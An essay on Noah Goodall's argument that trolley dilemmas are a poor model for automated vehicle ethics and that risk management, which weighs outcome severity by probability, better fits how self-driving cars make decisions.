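# Noah Goodall and the trolley-problem debate in automated vehicle ethics

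## Trolley cases and Goodall's view of them

Automated vehicle ethics studies how a vehicle driven by software should behave when its actions put people at risk. An automated vehicle here means one that does not rely on a human to step in at the moment of a crash. Much of the public discussion has focused on trolley cases, which are imagined dilemmas where harm is unavoidable, the options are few and the result of each is certain. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer and senior research scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, was among the first to argue that a car's behavior before a crash involves moral choices. He later argued that trolley cases are a poor model for most of those choices.

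### From the trolley to the tunnel

Trolley cases come from moral philosophy. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each case trades one life for five, yet most people would have the driver steer toward the one man and are appalled at what the judge would have to do. Foot explained this difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge, however, would be injuring one person in order to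 help others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a gap in this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander. The driver has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from five workmen and onto one. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody but lets five people die, so Foot's account implies that the bystander should not throw the switch. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw it. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a large man off a bridge in front of it, and everybody Thomson asked said that this would be wrong. Thomson proposed that the bystander at the switch redirects an existing threat without using means that violate anyone's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he survives.

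A trolley case is any one of these dilemmas. The trolley problem is the question of why people judge similar trolley cases differently. Lillehammer makes the same distinction in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays that shares Thomson's title, but notes that some writers use the phrase for a whole style of moral argument built on schematic examples. Journalists and Goodall tend to use it for a single dilemma. The distinction matters because an objection to one far-fetched dilemma may not apply to the question of why people's judgments differ.

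Foot knew that the certainty in these stories was artificial. In real life, she wrote, the lone workman might save himself by clinging to the tunnel wall while the tram went past. She set this uncertainty aside because a difference in the odds would have confused the comparison she wanted to make. She was asking whether aiming at a death is morally different from merely foreseeing it, not how a tram should be designed.

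In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) describes three substitutions that move the trolley dilemma onto a road. The automated vehicle replaces the trolley, its preprogrammed software replaces the bystander, and a roadway replaces the track. A tunnel wall, a tall bridge or a row of large trees keeps the car from driving onto the shoulder. In Goodall's version, a child runs into the road from behind a rock as a car approaches a tunnel. Braking alone will not slow the car enough, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

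The story Goodall used was already familiar. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, recalled in *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015) that he had raised a trolley variation for automated vehicles in early 2012. Jason Millar's "tunnel problem", in which a child trips in the middle of the lane, attracted hundreds of thousands of readers and commenters online, according to Queen's University's *The ethics of driverless cars*. Millar was less interested in whether the child or the passenger should die than in who should make that decision, because the car will follow whatever response somebody has programmed. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* presents a road version of the footbridge case, in which an empty, out-of-control car will hit five pedestrians unless a second car, with one passenger inside, drives itself into the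 first.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives a stricter definition of a trolley case for vehicles. The vehicle must choose between two actions with known consequences, each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and neither action can satisfy every party's interests. The example Goodall became known for in this debate does not meet this definition.

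### The 2014 argument

Goodall first presented the argument as a workshop poster in July 2013. The full version, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014), appeared in a transportation engineering journal. At the time, he knew of no published research on how a highly automated vehicle ought to crash. He argues that even a perfect automated vehicle will sometimes crash, that some of its choices before a crash are moral ones, and that there is no obvious way to put human morals into software.

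Goodall directs his argument for the first step at people who expect better engineering to make the question irrelevant. He imagines a car with complete knowledge of its surroundings and almost no reaction time, stopped at a traffic signal with other vehicles queued on every side. A distracted truck driver is approaching from behind. The car may be able to soften the impact, but it cannot avoid it. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that every possible movement ends in a collision.

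To avoid such states altogether, a car would have to predict what everything around it will do for as long as it takes to stop. In the book chapter *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) put that time at three seconds for a passenger car traveling at 100 km/h and eight for a loaded tractor trailer. Taking human drivers off the road would not remove the difficulty, since American vehicles had 256,000 crashes involving wildlife, 73,000 involving pedestrians and 51,000 involving cyclists in 2000. Some evidence also suggests that the truck example is plausible. In his lecture slides *Risk Management*, Goodall (2017) reported that in 7 of the 12 crashes of Google's automated vehicles over 19 months, another vehicle had struck the Google car from behind. That count supports the claim that careful cars get hit, but it does not measure how often the car had a choice about whom to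 hurt.

The person in the driver's seat also can't be counted on to take over. Highway designers allow drivers 200 to 400 meters to perceive and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h, or 7 to 14 seconds, and many crashes give far less notice. The software will therefore usually be in control when a crash happens. A human driver decides how to crash in the moment, under stress and with little information, whereas an automated vehicle follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier. Goodall sees no moral difficulty as long as some path avoids injury, because the vehicle takes the safest path. If every path causes injury, someone must have decided in advance which injuries are worse.

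His example, which he adapted from the writer Gary Marcus, takes place on a two-lane bridge. An oncoming bus veers into the automated vehicle's lane, and the vehicle has three options. It can veer left and off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus swings back into its own lane, which is unlikely given how far it has drifted, nobody crashes. If the bus stays where it is, the two vehicles collide at an offset, which carries a greater risk of injury than the head-on crash. Goodall stresses that the vehicle can only predict these outcomes. Keeling later used the example to show that trolley cases might really happen, but reduced it to two options, hitting the bus or hitting the side of the bridge, and left out the squeeze, where the uncertainty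 lies.

To compare the three paths, Goodall offers what he calls a primitive form of the function that the software would have to optimize:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here *X* is the set of possible outcomes of taking a given path, *s(x)* is the severity of outcome *x*, and *P(x | X)* is the probability of that outcome if the vehicle takes that path. For each path, the software multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the path with the lowest total.

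Goodall put no numbers into the formula, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose that going off the bridge has a severity of 80 and the head-on crash a severity of 40, both certain. Squeezing past has a 90% chance of a crash with severity 70 and a 10% chance of no harm. The totals are 80, 40 and 63, so the car hits the bus. Now suppose that those figures counted only the people in the car, and that injuries to passengers on a full bus add 50 to the severity of each collision. The totals become 80, 90 and 108, so the car drives off the bridge. Counting the passengers' injuries changes the decision, even though the road, speeds and probabilities stay the same.

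This is why Goodall calls severity the most morally difficult part of the equation, and the range of choices, outcomes and probabilities the most technically complex. Engineers can improve probability estimates with better sensors and more data, but these won't show them how to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale. Goodall considers using dollars, since insurers already publish damage estimates, but finds that a car minimizing cost would aim for the cheaper of two vehicles.

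His third step has the same difficulty. Fixed rules fail because computers follow them literally. A car forbidden to let any human come to harm could not brake hard, since hard braking causes whiplash, and might never leave the driveway. Minimizing total damage is easy to compute, but it can single out people in ways that many would find unfair. Software could instead learn ethics from human examples, but people under pressure do things they would not defend, such as pushing a neighboring car into oncoming traffic to save themselves, and a system trained on their behavior may learn to do the same. Goodall also worried that a manufacturer could hide a bias toward its own customers in a neural network, and that nobody would notice until long-term crash statistics revealed it.

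He proposed combining these approaches in three phases as the technology allowed. Vehicles would first follow openly agreed rules, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury. They would later learn from human ratings of real and simulated crashes, with the original rules as limits, and finally explain their decisions in ordinary language. Where the rules conflicted or did not cover a situation, the vehicle should brake and evade. Some of the scholars cited in *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) still favor an approach like the second phase, combining lay moral intuitions with expert judgment.

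In the book chapter, Goodall answers nine criticisms of this line of research, and two of his replies point toward his later position. One criticism is that crashes requiring complex ethical decisions are extremely unlikely. Goodall replies that far-fetched examples give this impression, but that a vehicle needs ethics wherever there is risk, and driving always carries some. He notes that Google's engineers had already had to ask what a car should do about a cat, a deer or a child in the road. He considers these problems more complex than the trolley case, which involves one decision with known consequences. When a cat is in the road, it is uncertain what will happen next and even whether the car has identified the cat correctly.

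The other criticism is that human drivers rarely make ethical decisions, so it is unfair to demand them of machines. Goodall answers that drivers often make such decisions without noticing. A driver who speeds, or who crosses the yellow line to give a cyclist more room, shifts risk from one person to another, and Americans drive 4.8 trillion kilometers a year. Both replies depend on a broad definition of an ethical decision. They do not show that cases like the bridge are common, and a critic could accept the cyclist example and still think the bridge is not worth an engineer's time. But if Goodall is right about the cyclist, the rarity of dramatic crashes is no reason to abandon the subject. He had taken up the same theme by September 2014 in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, which considers when a vehicle should accept a small risk to its own passengers to protect other road users.

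### The 2016 verdict

Two years later, Goodall addressed the trolley cases themselves. He wrote that research on automated vehicle ethics can start with them but should not end there, and he described two uses for them.

Trolley cases reveal people's intuitions, including ones they cannot explain. A researcher can change a single detail while keeping the death toll fixed and see whether people's answers change. If people object to pushing the man off the footbridge but accept dropping him through a trapdoor, physical contact or closeness to the victim may be part of what troubles them. This is the trolley problem in the philosophers' sense, and researchers still use the method. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate automated vehicles. They gave the experts two trolley-like cases, then altered the details to find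 out which principles led them to change their minds or stand firm. Surveys of the general public have used similar cases with far more people.

The cases are also useful for testing a rule. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet, a rule of maximizing overall safety would always have the car hit the helmeted rider, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find this unfair, and Goodall had complained in 2014 that such a policy targets those who paid for safety and spares those who did not. He concludes cautiously that either the car should ignore helmets or maximizing safety is too simple a goal. Even if no car ever faces this exact choice, the example shows a consequence of the rule that its designers may not have intended.

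Goodall sets these uses against four common criticisms. The first is that trolley cases offer a false choice between two options. He replies that limiting the options is mainly meant to make discussion easier, but concedes that it hides something important. A real car at the tunnel might swerve as far as it could without touching the wall, and the child might move just enough to survive. Trolley cases leave out actions that spread the danger in this way.

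Critics also object that the outcomes in trolley cases are predetermined. Experts can confidently predict the results of only the most catastrophic crashes. Survival in the rest depends on factors as arbitrary as age and sobriety. A 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk passenger is twice as likely to die as a sober one. Critics also say that trolley cases assume perfect knowledge of the surroundings. Goodall describes a car that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. To decide whether to change lanes, the car needs a figure for how bad each possible collision would be, so it needs the severity term from 2014 even though probably nobody will be hurt.

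The criticism that troubled Goodall most was that trolley cases are unrealistic. Most drivers will never be in a fatal collision, let alone one that leaves time for reflection, and few can remember a moment at the wheel that felt like a moral choice. Goodall agrees that trolley cases are unrealistic, but argues that ordinary driving still involves moral choices. A driver who swerves around a jaywalker accepts a slight risk to herself to protect someone to whom she owes no legal duty. She may do it by instinct, but a programmer writing the same maneuver into software has to decide how much risk to the passenger is acceptable.

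Goodall wrote the paper partly because he worried that trolley cases made research on automated vehicle ethics easy to dismiss. He suspected that journalists liked these cases because they are well known, offer a stark choice, have outcomes that are certain and carry an obvious moral. He thought the press was using them to represent a much wider range of decisions, most of them subtler and many with no life at stake, and people could mistake the trolley cases for the whole subject. "The trolley problem is easy to attack," he wrote, and a critic who had shown that the tunnel case was absurd could go on to call all research in the field unnecessary or wasteful.

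Goodall's 2017 slides suggest that he was hearing objections to trolley cases from industry. He lists complaints that the examples are outlandish, such as choosing whether to hit a criminal or a nun, that resources spent on rare scenarios would be better spent preventing the mistakes that lead to crashes, and that the exercise is a little disrespectful to developers. They also note that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked developers to consider ethics in its 2016 guidelines and dropped the request in 2017. Goodall does not blame trolley cases for the change, but he expected that any specific ethical standards would now have to come from industry. He proposed keeping the cases for probing intuitions and testing rules, and building the rest of the field on risk management, which means deciding which risks to accept and how to divide them among the people exposed.

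## Goodall's alternative: managing risk

Goodall's alternative keeps the moral questions that trolley cases raise but doesn't assume that outcomes are certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes that people often use the word "risk" vaguely. Goodall uses the risk analyst's definition, the severity of a bad outcome multiplied by its probability. A nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people carries a risk of one expected death, and its managers can weigh that figure against the cost of a safety improvement. Risk managers usually deal with large hazards such as radiation, flooding and terrorism. Goodall proposed applying their methods to the decisions a car makes from moment to moment.

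The software lists the car's possible actions and the possible outcomes of each, then compares the actions using the arithmetic of Goodall's 2014 severity formula. Goodall now called an outcome's severity score its magnitude, and he applied the calculation to ordinary driving as well as to crashes.

Comparing the magnitudes of different outcomes requires a common unit, and public bodies already use the value of a statistical life. This is the sum they will spend to prevent one expected death among many people who each face a small risk. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation put it at $9.4 million and valued an hour of a traveler's time at $13.30. At these values, preventing one death is worth about 707,000 hours of travel time, or roughly 80 years. Injuries can be valued as a percentage of the same sum, and Goodall's 2017 slides list a superficial cut at 0.3% and a ruptured liver at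 59.3%.

### The car behind the truck

Goodall took his main example from a Google patent. Teller and Lombrozo (2015), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, describe a car that has stopped behind a large truck, which partly hides a traffic light. The car could move into the left lane for a better view. They give full knowledge of the light a value of 100. The car has a 60% chance of reading the light correctly from where it is and a 90% chance from the left lane, so it can expect to gain 30 by moving. Against this gain it sets the bad events that might follow:

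| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Magnitude × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses a useful view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful data | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
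| The car can no longer make a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if planned, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

If the car is not planning to turn right, the costs come to 8 and the move scores 30 − 8 = 22. That is above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. A planned right turn raises the costs to 58, so the car stays in its lane.

These numbers are illustrations, Goodall warns that a real system might use others, and a patent does not show that any car drives this way. The example still contains moral judgments. It treats hitting a pedestrian as 2,000 times as bad as missing a turn, but hitting a pedestrian is so unlikely that it adds only as much to the total as losing a camera view. With no turn planned and everything else unchanged, the car would still change lanes if the chance of hitting a pedestrian were almost thirteen times higher. Somebody has to decide whether a better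 view of a traffic light is worth that extra risk. Teller and Lombrozo (2022) obtained a later patent with the same title for Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project. They suggest a larger magnitude for hitting a police car or ambulance than for hitting other vehicles, and they count annoying a passenger as a bad outcome.

The car can also choose from more than two options. If a maneuver is too risky, the software can evaluate a smaller version of it. One of the patent's examples covers shifts to the left from a millimeter to two meters. Goodall had complained that trolley cases leave out this kind of compromise.

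### The pedestrian and the blind spot

Goodall's example of uncertain sensor readings gave probabilities but no magnitudes: 90% that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk, 70% that she will run out and 98% that the blind spot is clear. Suppose that if the car stays in its lane, it will hit her whenever she runs out, and that if it changes lanes, it will have a collision whenever the blind spot is occupied. Staying then carries a 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% chance of hitting her, and moving carries a 2% chance of a side collision. If *m*ₚ is the magnitude of hitting the pedestrian and *m*ₛ the magnitude of the side collision, moving has the lower total when

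$$0.02\,m_s < 0.63\,m_p, \quad \text{or} \quad m_s < 31.5\,m_p$$

Moving is therefore better unless the side collision is more than 31.5 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian. Few people would think it is, so the probabilities are nearly enough to decide this case. But if braking would save her nine times out of ten, the chance of hitting her falls to 6.3% and the break-even ratio falls to 3.15. If there might be a car with four people in the blind spot, the decision could then depend on how bad each collision is, which the arithmetic doesn't determine.

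The probabilities may also be wrong. If the blind spot is actually clear only 90% of the time, the original break-even ratio drops from 31.5 to 6.3. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes more generally that treating probabilities as known is a simplification, because experts sometimes make mistakes. Goodall agreed, writing alongside the Google example that such a calculation "should also consider uncertainty."

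### What the method offers

Goodall thought that risk management would make a car's behavior easier to investigate. After a crash or near miss, investigators could ask for the car's calculations and trace why it acted as it did, which is harder with a neural network. Engineers could then update a probability based on recent experience, or change a magnitude to reflect what society wants, for instance by giving every human life the same value. They could also tune the magnitudes until people found the car's driving reasonable and predictable.

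This transparency depends on what manufacturers disclose. Goodall warned in 2014 that companies might treat even an explicit table of responses as proprietary, and that such a table might be too complex for any one person to understand. If the car used a model trained on data to estimate a 70% chance that the pedestrian would run out, a record of that estimate may not show the reasons for it.

Another advantage of the method is that it always produces a decision, even if only to hold course. Strict rules can conflict and leave a vehicle with no instruction, and stopping abruptly is often dangerous on a fast road. Ranked rules can also encourage reckless behavior. Goodall cites a 2015 proposal by Gerdes and Thornton in which a car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle when it could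 have braked and had a much milder crash. Weighing outcomes by their probability avoids this mistake, but the method can still produce a bad decision if the magnitudes are badly chosen.

### The faults Goodall admits

Most of the faults Goodall describes concern who bears the risk. A 2014 patent by Dolgov and Urmson describes a car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximize overall safety, the car would move toward the small car. Goodall presumes this is because hitting the truck would do more harm. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. The calculation gives every life the same value, but it shifts risk from one group to another without anyone's consent. This seems unfair to Goodall, although the public might accept it if the software's logic were open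 and its designers could justify it.

A rule can also discriminate by accident. To improve safety, designers might make an automated vehicle keep a longer gap behind vehicles that do unusual damage in a crash, which tend to be heavy. More of its crashes would then involve small, cheap cars. If most of their owners have low incomes, the rule would put poorer people at greater risk. Goodall wants the designers of such a rule to defend it in moral terms, though he does not say it is unethical.

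Goodall also warns against misusing the value of a statistical life. Officials use it to choose between safety measures when nobody knows whose lives the measures will save. It doesn't mean someone can pay $9.4 million and legally kill a person, and most people would not consult it before rescuing trapped miners. He therefore suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

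A maneuver that gives one person a 10% chance of dying has the same expected deaths, 0.1, as one that gives ten people a 1% chance each, so the ordinary calculation treats them as equal. Goodall gave no formula for his alternative, but squaring each person's probability of death is a simple way to try it. The first maneuver then scores 0.1² = 0.01 and the second 10 × 0.01² = 0.001, so concentrating the danger on one person counts as ten times worse. That fits the common view that nobody should carry a heavy risk for other people's benefit.

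The squared rule has its own problems. Fifty people at 1% risk each would score 0.005, half as much as one person at 10%, even though the expected number of deaths is five times higher. A fleet that followed this rule could kill more people because the rule favors spreading risk. The score also depends on how the software divides up time. Ten separate 1% risks to the same person score a tenth as much as a single 10% risk, though the overall danger is almost the same. A car that recalculates many times a second could divide a serious risk into parts that barely affect the score, so Goodall's suggestion would need a rule for what counts as one exposure.

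In his slides, Goodall raises a broader concern about cost-benefit analysis, the main form of risk management in the United States. He notes that it was meant for large, slow decisions, that its results often need human guidance, and that it "often horrifies the public." He proposes that engineers and other experts calculate probabilities, while elected officials, regulators and juries set magnitudes. The slow decision would then be made before the car is on the road. Engineers might not be the right people to make it, since it can involve judging how much extra danger is acceptable in exchange for more traffic. The slides include an example based on the rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see. On a strict reading of the rule, a lane carries 1,367 automated vehicles an hour. A looser reading allows gaps of less than a second and raises the figure to 4,108.

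For questions of fairness, Goodall turned to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes between the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide on it. These roles can overlap, since a passenger both takes a risk and benefits from the trip. Hansson's seven questions ask:

- how far the exposed people benefit from the risk
- whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair
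- whether redistribution or compensation could make it fairer
- how far the exposed people decide on the risk themselves
- whether they have access to all the relevant information
- whether there are some whom nobody can inform or include in the decision
- whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure

The answers to most of these questions are unfavorable for the driver of the small car in the lane example. She gains nothing from the automated vehicle's position, probably doesn't know the reason for it and had no say in it, while the company that chose it profits from selling the vehicle. The questions help identify the unfairness, but an engineer can't use them to calculate how many centimeters to move the vehicle back toward the truck. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, later used the same roles in a three-step method for finding ethically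 problematic combinations of them.

### Nyholm and Smids's three differences

Nyholm and Smids, two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, reached a similar view of trolley cases in the same year. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), they imagine a heavy truck that veers toward a car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the sidewalk, where it will hit an elderly pedestrian. They argue that programming a car for such a crash differs in three important ways from the trolley case it resembles.

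Trolley cases differ from the programming of automated cars in who decides and when. In a trolley case, a single person must act on the spot and may consider only a few facts. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers, ordinary citizens and others have a stake in a car's software, and they can plan ahead and consider anything they think relevant. Different principles may suit the two situations. Nyholm and Smids report a reviewer's suggestion that minimizing expected deaths may be easier to justify as a policy set in advance than as a standard for judging a driver in an emergency. Goodall had already contrasted the driver's snap decision with the programmer's advance decision, though he said less about how the people with a stake should reach agreement.

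The next difference is responsibility. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls that students often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing the man off the footbridge, and that teachers usually tell them to set the question aside. But responsibility could not be set aside after an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. People wanted to know who was to blame and how the company would prevent another death.

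Goodall's 2016 paper does not develop this point, but he came close to it two years earlier. He imagined a distracted driver about to hit a stopped automated vehicle from behind, with a pedestrian on the crosswalk ahead. The automated vehicle can escape by pulling into the next lane, but the driver may then hit the pedestrian. A vehicle programmed to minimize total harm would stay put even if the impact left its passenger quadriplegic, because its programming would not account for the passenger being blameless. Goodall thought most people would find this unacceptable. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen offers one way to take fault into account. As Nyholm summarizes the argument, it can be fair for someone whose recklessness caused the danger to bear more of the risk. Software could apply this principle by giving less weight to harm to that person, but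 it would have to determine fault before the crash.

Goodall agrees most closely with Nyholm and Smids on the last difference, between the certain outcomes of standard trolley cases and the risks an automated car must weigh. In the truck example, the car can't determine how heavy the truck's load is, whether its driver will brake at the last moment, how slippery the road is or whether the pedestrian will jump clear. Nyholm and Smids consider reasoning about such risks "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Many people might think it wrong to swerve into the pedestrian if this was certain to kill him. Nyholm and Smids ask what these people would think if the chance of killing him were 10%, or just 1%, and suggest that many would accept a 1% risk to him to save five passengers.

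Their question also raises a problem for Goodall's arithmetic. Suppose all five passengers will die unless the car swerves. Swerving causes 1 expected death if it is certain to kill the pedestrian, 0.1 if the chance is 10%, and 0.01 if it is 1%. All of these are well below five, so minimizing expected deaths means swerving every time, and squaring the probabilities doesn't change that. If it is wrong to swerve when the pedestrian will certainly die but right when the risk is 1%, something besides the total must matter, perhaps a limit on the danger a car may impose on a bystander. Goodall's 2014 paper cites Hansson's observation that radiation guidelines combine minimizing total harm with a dose limit for each individual. A car could likewise minimize total risk while keeping each person's risk below a cap, but somebody would have to choose the cap.

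The two 2016 papers arose independently. Nyholm later wrote that he and Smids had the idea for theirs in 2015 and soon learned that Goodall had had it too. Nyholm and Smids thank Goodall for his comments, so they were in contact before publication. By 2023 Nyholm considered the comparison with trolley cases useful, if only because working out the differences helps show what matters most in real crashes.

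### Keeling's reply

Keeling accepts that real collisions involve risk, but denies that this makes trolley cases irrelevant. His argument uses a standard model of decision-making under risk, in which the car chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

$$\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Each *ωᵢ* is a way the world might be, such as one in which a pedestrian steps into the road. *cr(ωᵢ)* is the probability the car assigns to that world, and *u(xᵢ)* is the moral value of the action's outcome in it. In a trolley case, the actual world is given, so the choice depends only on *u*. Keeling argues that calculating expected utility is pointless until someone has settled what utility is. Trolley cases help with this by showing which features of an outcome matter, such as whether the car kills someone or merely allows them to die.

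This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that risk makes trolley cases useless, but it hardly applies to Goodall. Keeling lists him among those who challenge trolley cases, yet attributes the argument from risk only to Nyholm and Smids and to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Goodall's magnitudes play the same role as Keeling's *u*, except that they mostly measure harm. Goodall had already called severity the most morally difficult part of the calculation, and he still saw a use for trolley cases in probing intuitions and testing rules. Their remaining disagreement is about where magnitudes should come from. Goodall looks mainly to official figures and society's preferences, whereas Keeling would also use philosophical cases to work out what the figures should measure. The Google patent shows why such cases might help. It rates hitting a pedestrian as five times as bad as being hit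 by an oncoming vehicle, and if its designers considered a case in which the car must choose between the two, they would at least have to defend that ratio.

Trolley cases help less with the lane-position example. The driver of the small car can object to the extra danger even if she never has a crash. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include facts about how the car acted, so *u* could in principle count an unfair exposure to risk as bad in itself. But in a trolley case, the agent's choice settles with certainty who is harmed, so such cases can't show how much it matters to expose someone to a small chance of harm. To judge that, researchers need cases that state the odds, like the 10% and 1% versions that Nyholm and Smids proposed.

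## Whether trolley cases are too unrealistic to matter

People who call trolley cases unrealistic may mean that such cases are rare, technically impossible, or useless to designers even if they occur. These claims need different evidence. Crash statistics are evidence about how rare the cases are, but not about whether an imagined case can expose a bad rule.

### How often they happen

In 2016, Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X project, said that the company's cars had never had to choose between hitting a baby stroller and hitting a grandmother. He added that such a choice would usually mean the car had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier, according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). Anthony and De Freitas (2019), a technology executive and a Harvard psychology researcher, wrote in *Why the "trolley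 problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* that there was no evidence of human drivers facing instant choices between two fatal outcomes either. But crash records may not reveal such choices, because they show what a vehicle hit and not necessarily what else it could have hit.

Driverless fleets have driven far more miles since then. Waymo has analyzed its own crash data and found that its driverless cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. This is good evidence that the cars avoid many of the crashes in which a dilemma might arise, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining crashes involved a choice about whom to hurt.

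A driving record with no dilemmas in it would be weak evidence that they are too rare to matter. Goodall's 2014 paper gives the American rate in 2009 as one vehicle in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles. If one in a hundred of those vehicles could have chosen a different victim, there would be one such case every 6.5 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles would have about a 1.5% chance of meeting even one. Yet Americans drove almost 3 trillion miles in 2009, enough for about 450 cases. To count them, investigators would need to know which other paths each car's software had evaluated and what it had predicted would happen on them.

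In his 2016 paper, Goodall answers the objection that trolley cases are rare by pointing to the risks of ordinary driving rather than to fatal crashes. Designers must decide where a car sits in its lane, how far it stays behind the vehicle ahead, and how much room it leaves for a pedestrian, including whether that room should change with the pedestrian's behavior or appearance. Each choice carries a small risk of a crash and affects who bears it. If a lane position caused one extra sideswipe per hundred million miles, it would cause almost 30,000 a year over the distance Americans drove in 2009. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* similarly argues that both writers on dilemmas and engineers overlook how everyday maneuvers redistribute risk. The writers treat the collision as certain and discuss only its severity, while the engineers concentrate on making collisions less likely.

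In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich cites Goodall as arguing against trolley cases because they are rare, but Goodall had reported this as other people's criticism and partly answered it. Goodall did accept that most drivers will never face a trolley case, and he wrote in *More Than Trolleys* (2019) that life-or-death dilemmas "may be rare in practice." He used this as a reason to study other situations as well, not to abandon the ethics of automated vehicles.

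Himmelreich himself rejects the objection. He argues that rare events will still happen over a long enough period, and that a car needs some programmed response to an unavoidable collision whether or not one occurs. The first argument works only if trolley cases are possible, and he later questions whether they are.

### Whether they can happen

A trolley case requires that the car cannot avoid a collision but still has enough control to determine who gets hurt. Himmelreich suspects that these conditions rarely occur together. A collision might become unavoidable because the car's systems fail, but the failures may be correlated, so a car that has lost its brakes may have lost its steering too.

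If the car is working normally and a pedestrian suddenly appears, at low speed it has time to choose between hitting her and hitting a wall. She might die, but the passenger might only be injured, so the harms differ in kind. At high speed, either crash would kill someone, but a speed high enough to ensure the passenger's death probably leaves the car with too little control to choose. Himmelreich says only that the two conditions "might be inconsistent," because the answer depends on engineering facts he does not try to settle.

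His low-speed case still contains a moral choice between the pedestrian's possible death and the passenger's injury, though it doesn't isolate one value as neatly as a philosopher might like. Both of his pedestrian cases also put the passenger in danger. The philosopher Patrick Lin instead imagined a car that will hit both an eight-year-old girl and an eighty-year-old grandmother unless it swerves into one of them. A car can kill a pedestrian at a speed its passengers would easily survive, so in Lin's case the harms can be equal while the car still has some control.

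Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, discusses Lin's case and argues that the car should brake in a straight line because of how tires grip the road. A rolling tire grips better than a sliding one, but it starts to slide if the force on it is too great. Braking and steering both use this limited grip, so a car that swerves must brake less hard or risk a skid.

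If a car brakes less while swerving, it hits whatever is in its new path at a higher speed. Davnall cites research that found a pedestrian's risk of death was more than five times higher at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h. If the car skids, other people can't predict its path, and it may spin and crash sideways. Davnall also cites data on 30 mph impacts, in which drivers had a 3% risk of death in frontal crashes and a 25% risk when another vehicle struck them from the side.

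Goodall had written in 2014 that braking while swerving is often more effective than braking alone at highway speeds. Simple mechanics supports him. Let *v* be the car's speed, *a* the greatest acceleration its tires can provide in any direction, and *d* the sideways distance it must move to miss an obstacle. Then, ignoring reaction time,

$$\text{distance to stop} = \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \text{distance to move aside} = v\sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}}$$

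A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, while the distance it travels as it moves aside grows in proportion to its speed. If the car can brake or accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² and must move 2 meters to the side to clear an obstacle, then at 100 km/h it needs about 48 meters to stop but only 20 to move aside. At 30 km/h it needs about 4 meters to stop and 6 to move aside. This comparison makes swerving look easier than it is, because the car is still moving sideways at almost 6 m/s when it clears the obstacle and needs about two more meters of open road to the side to straighten out.

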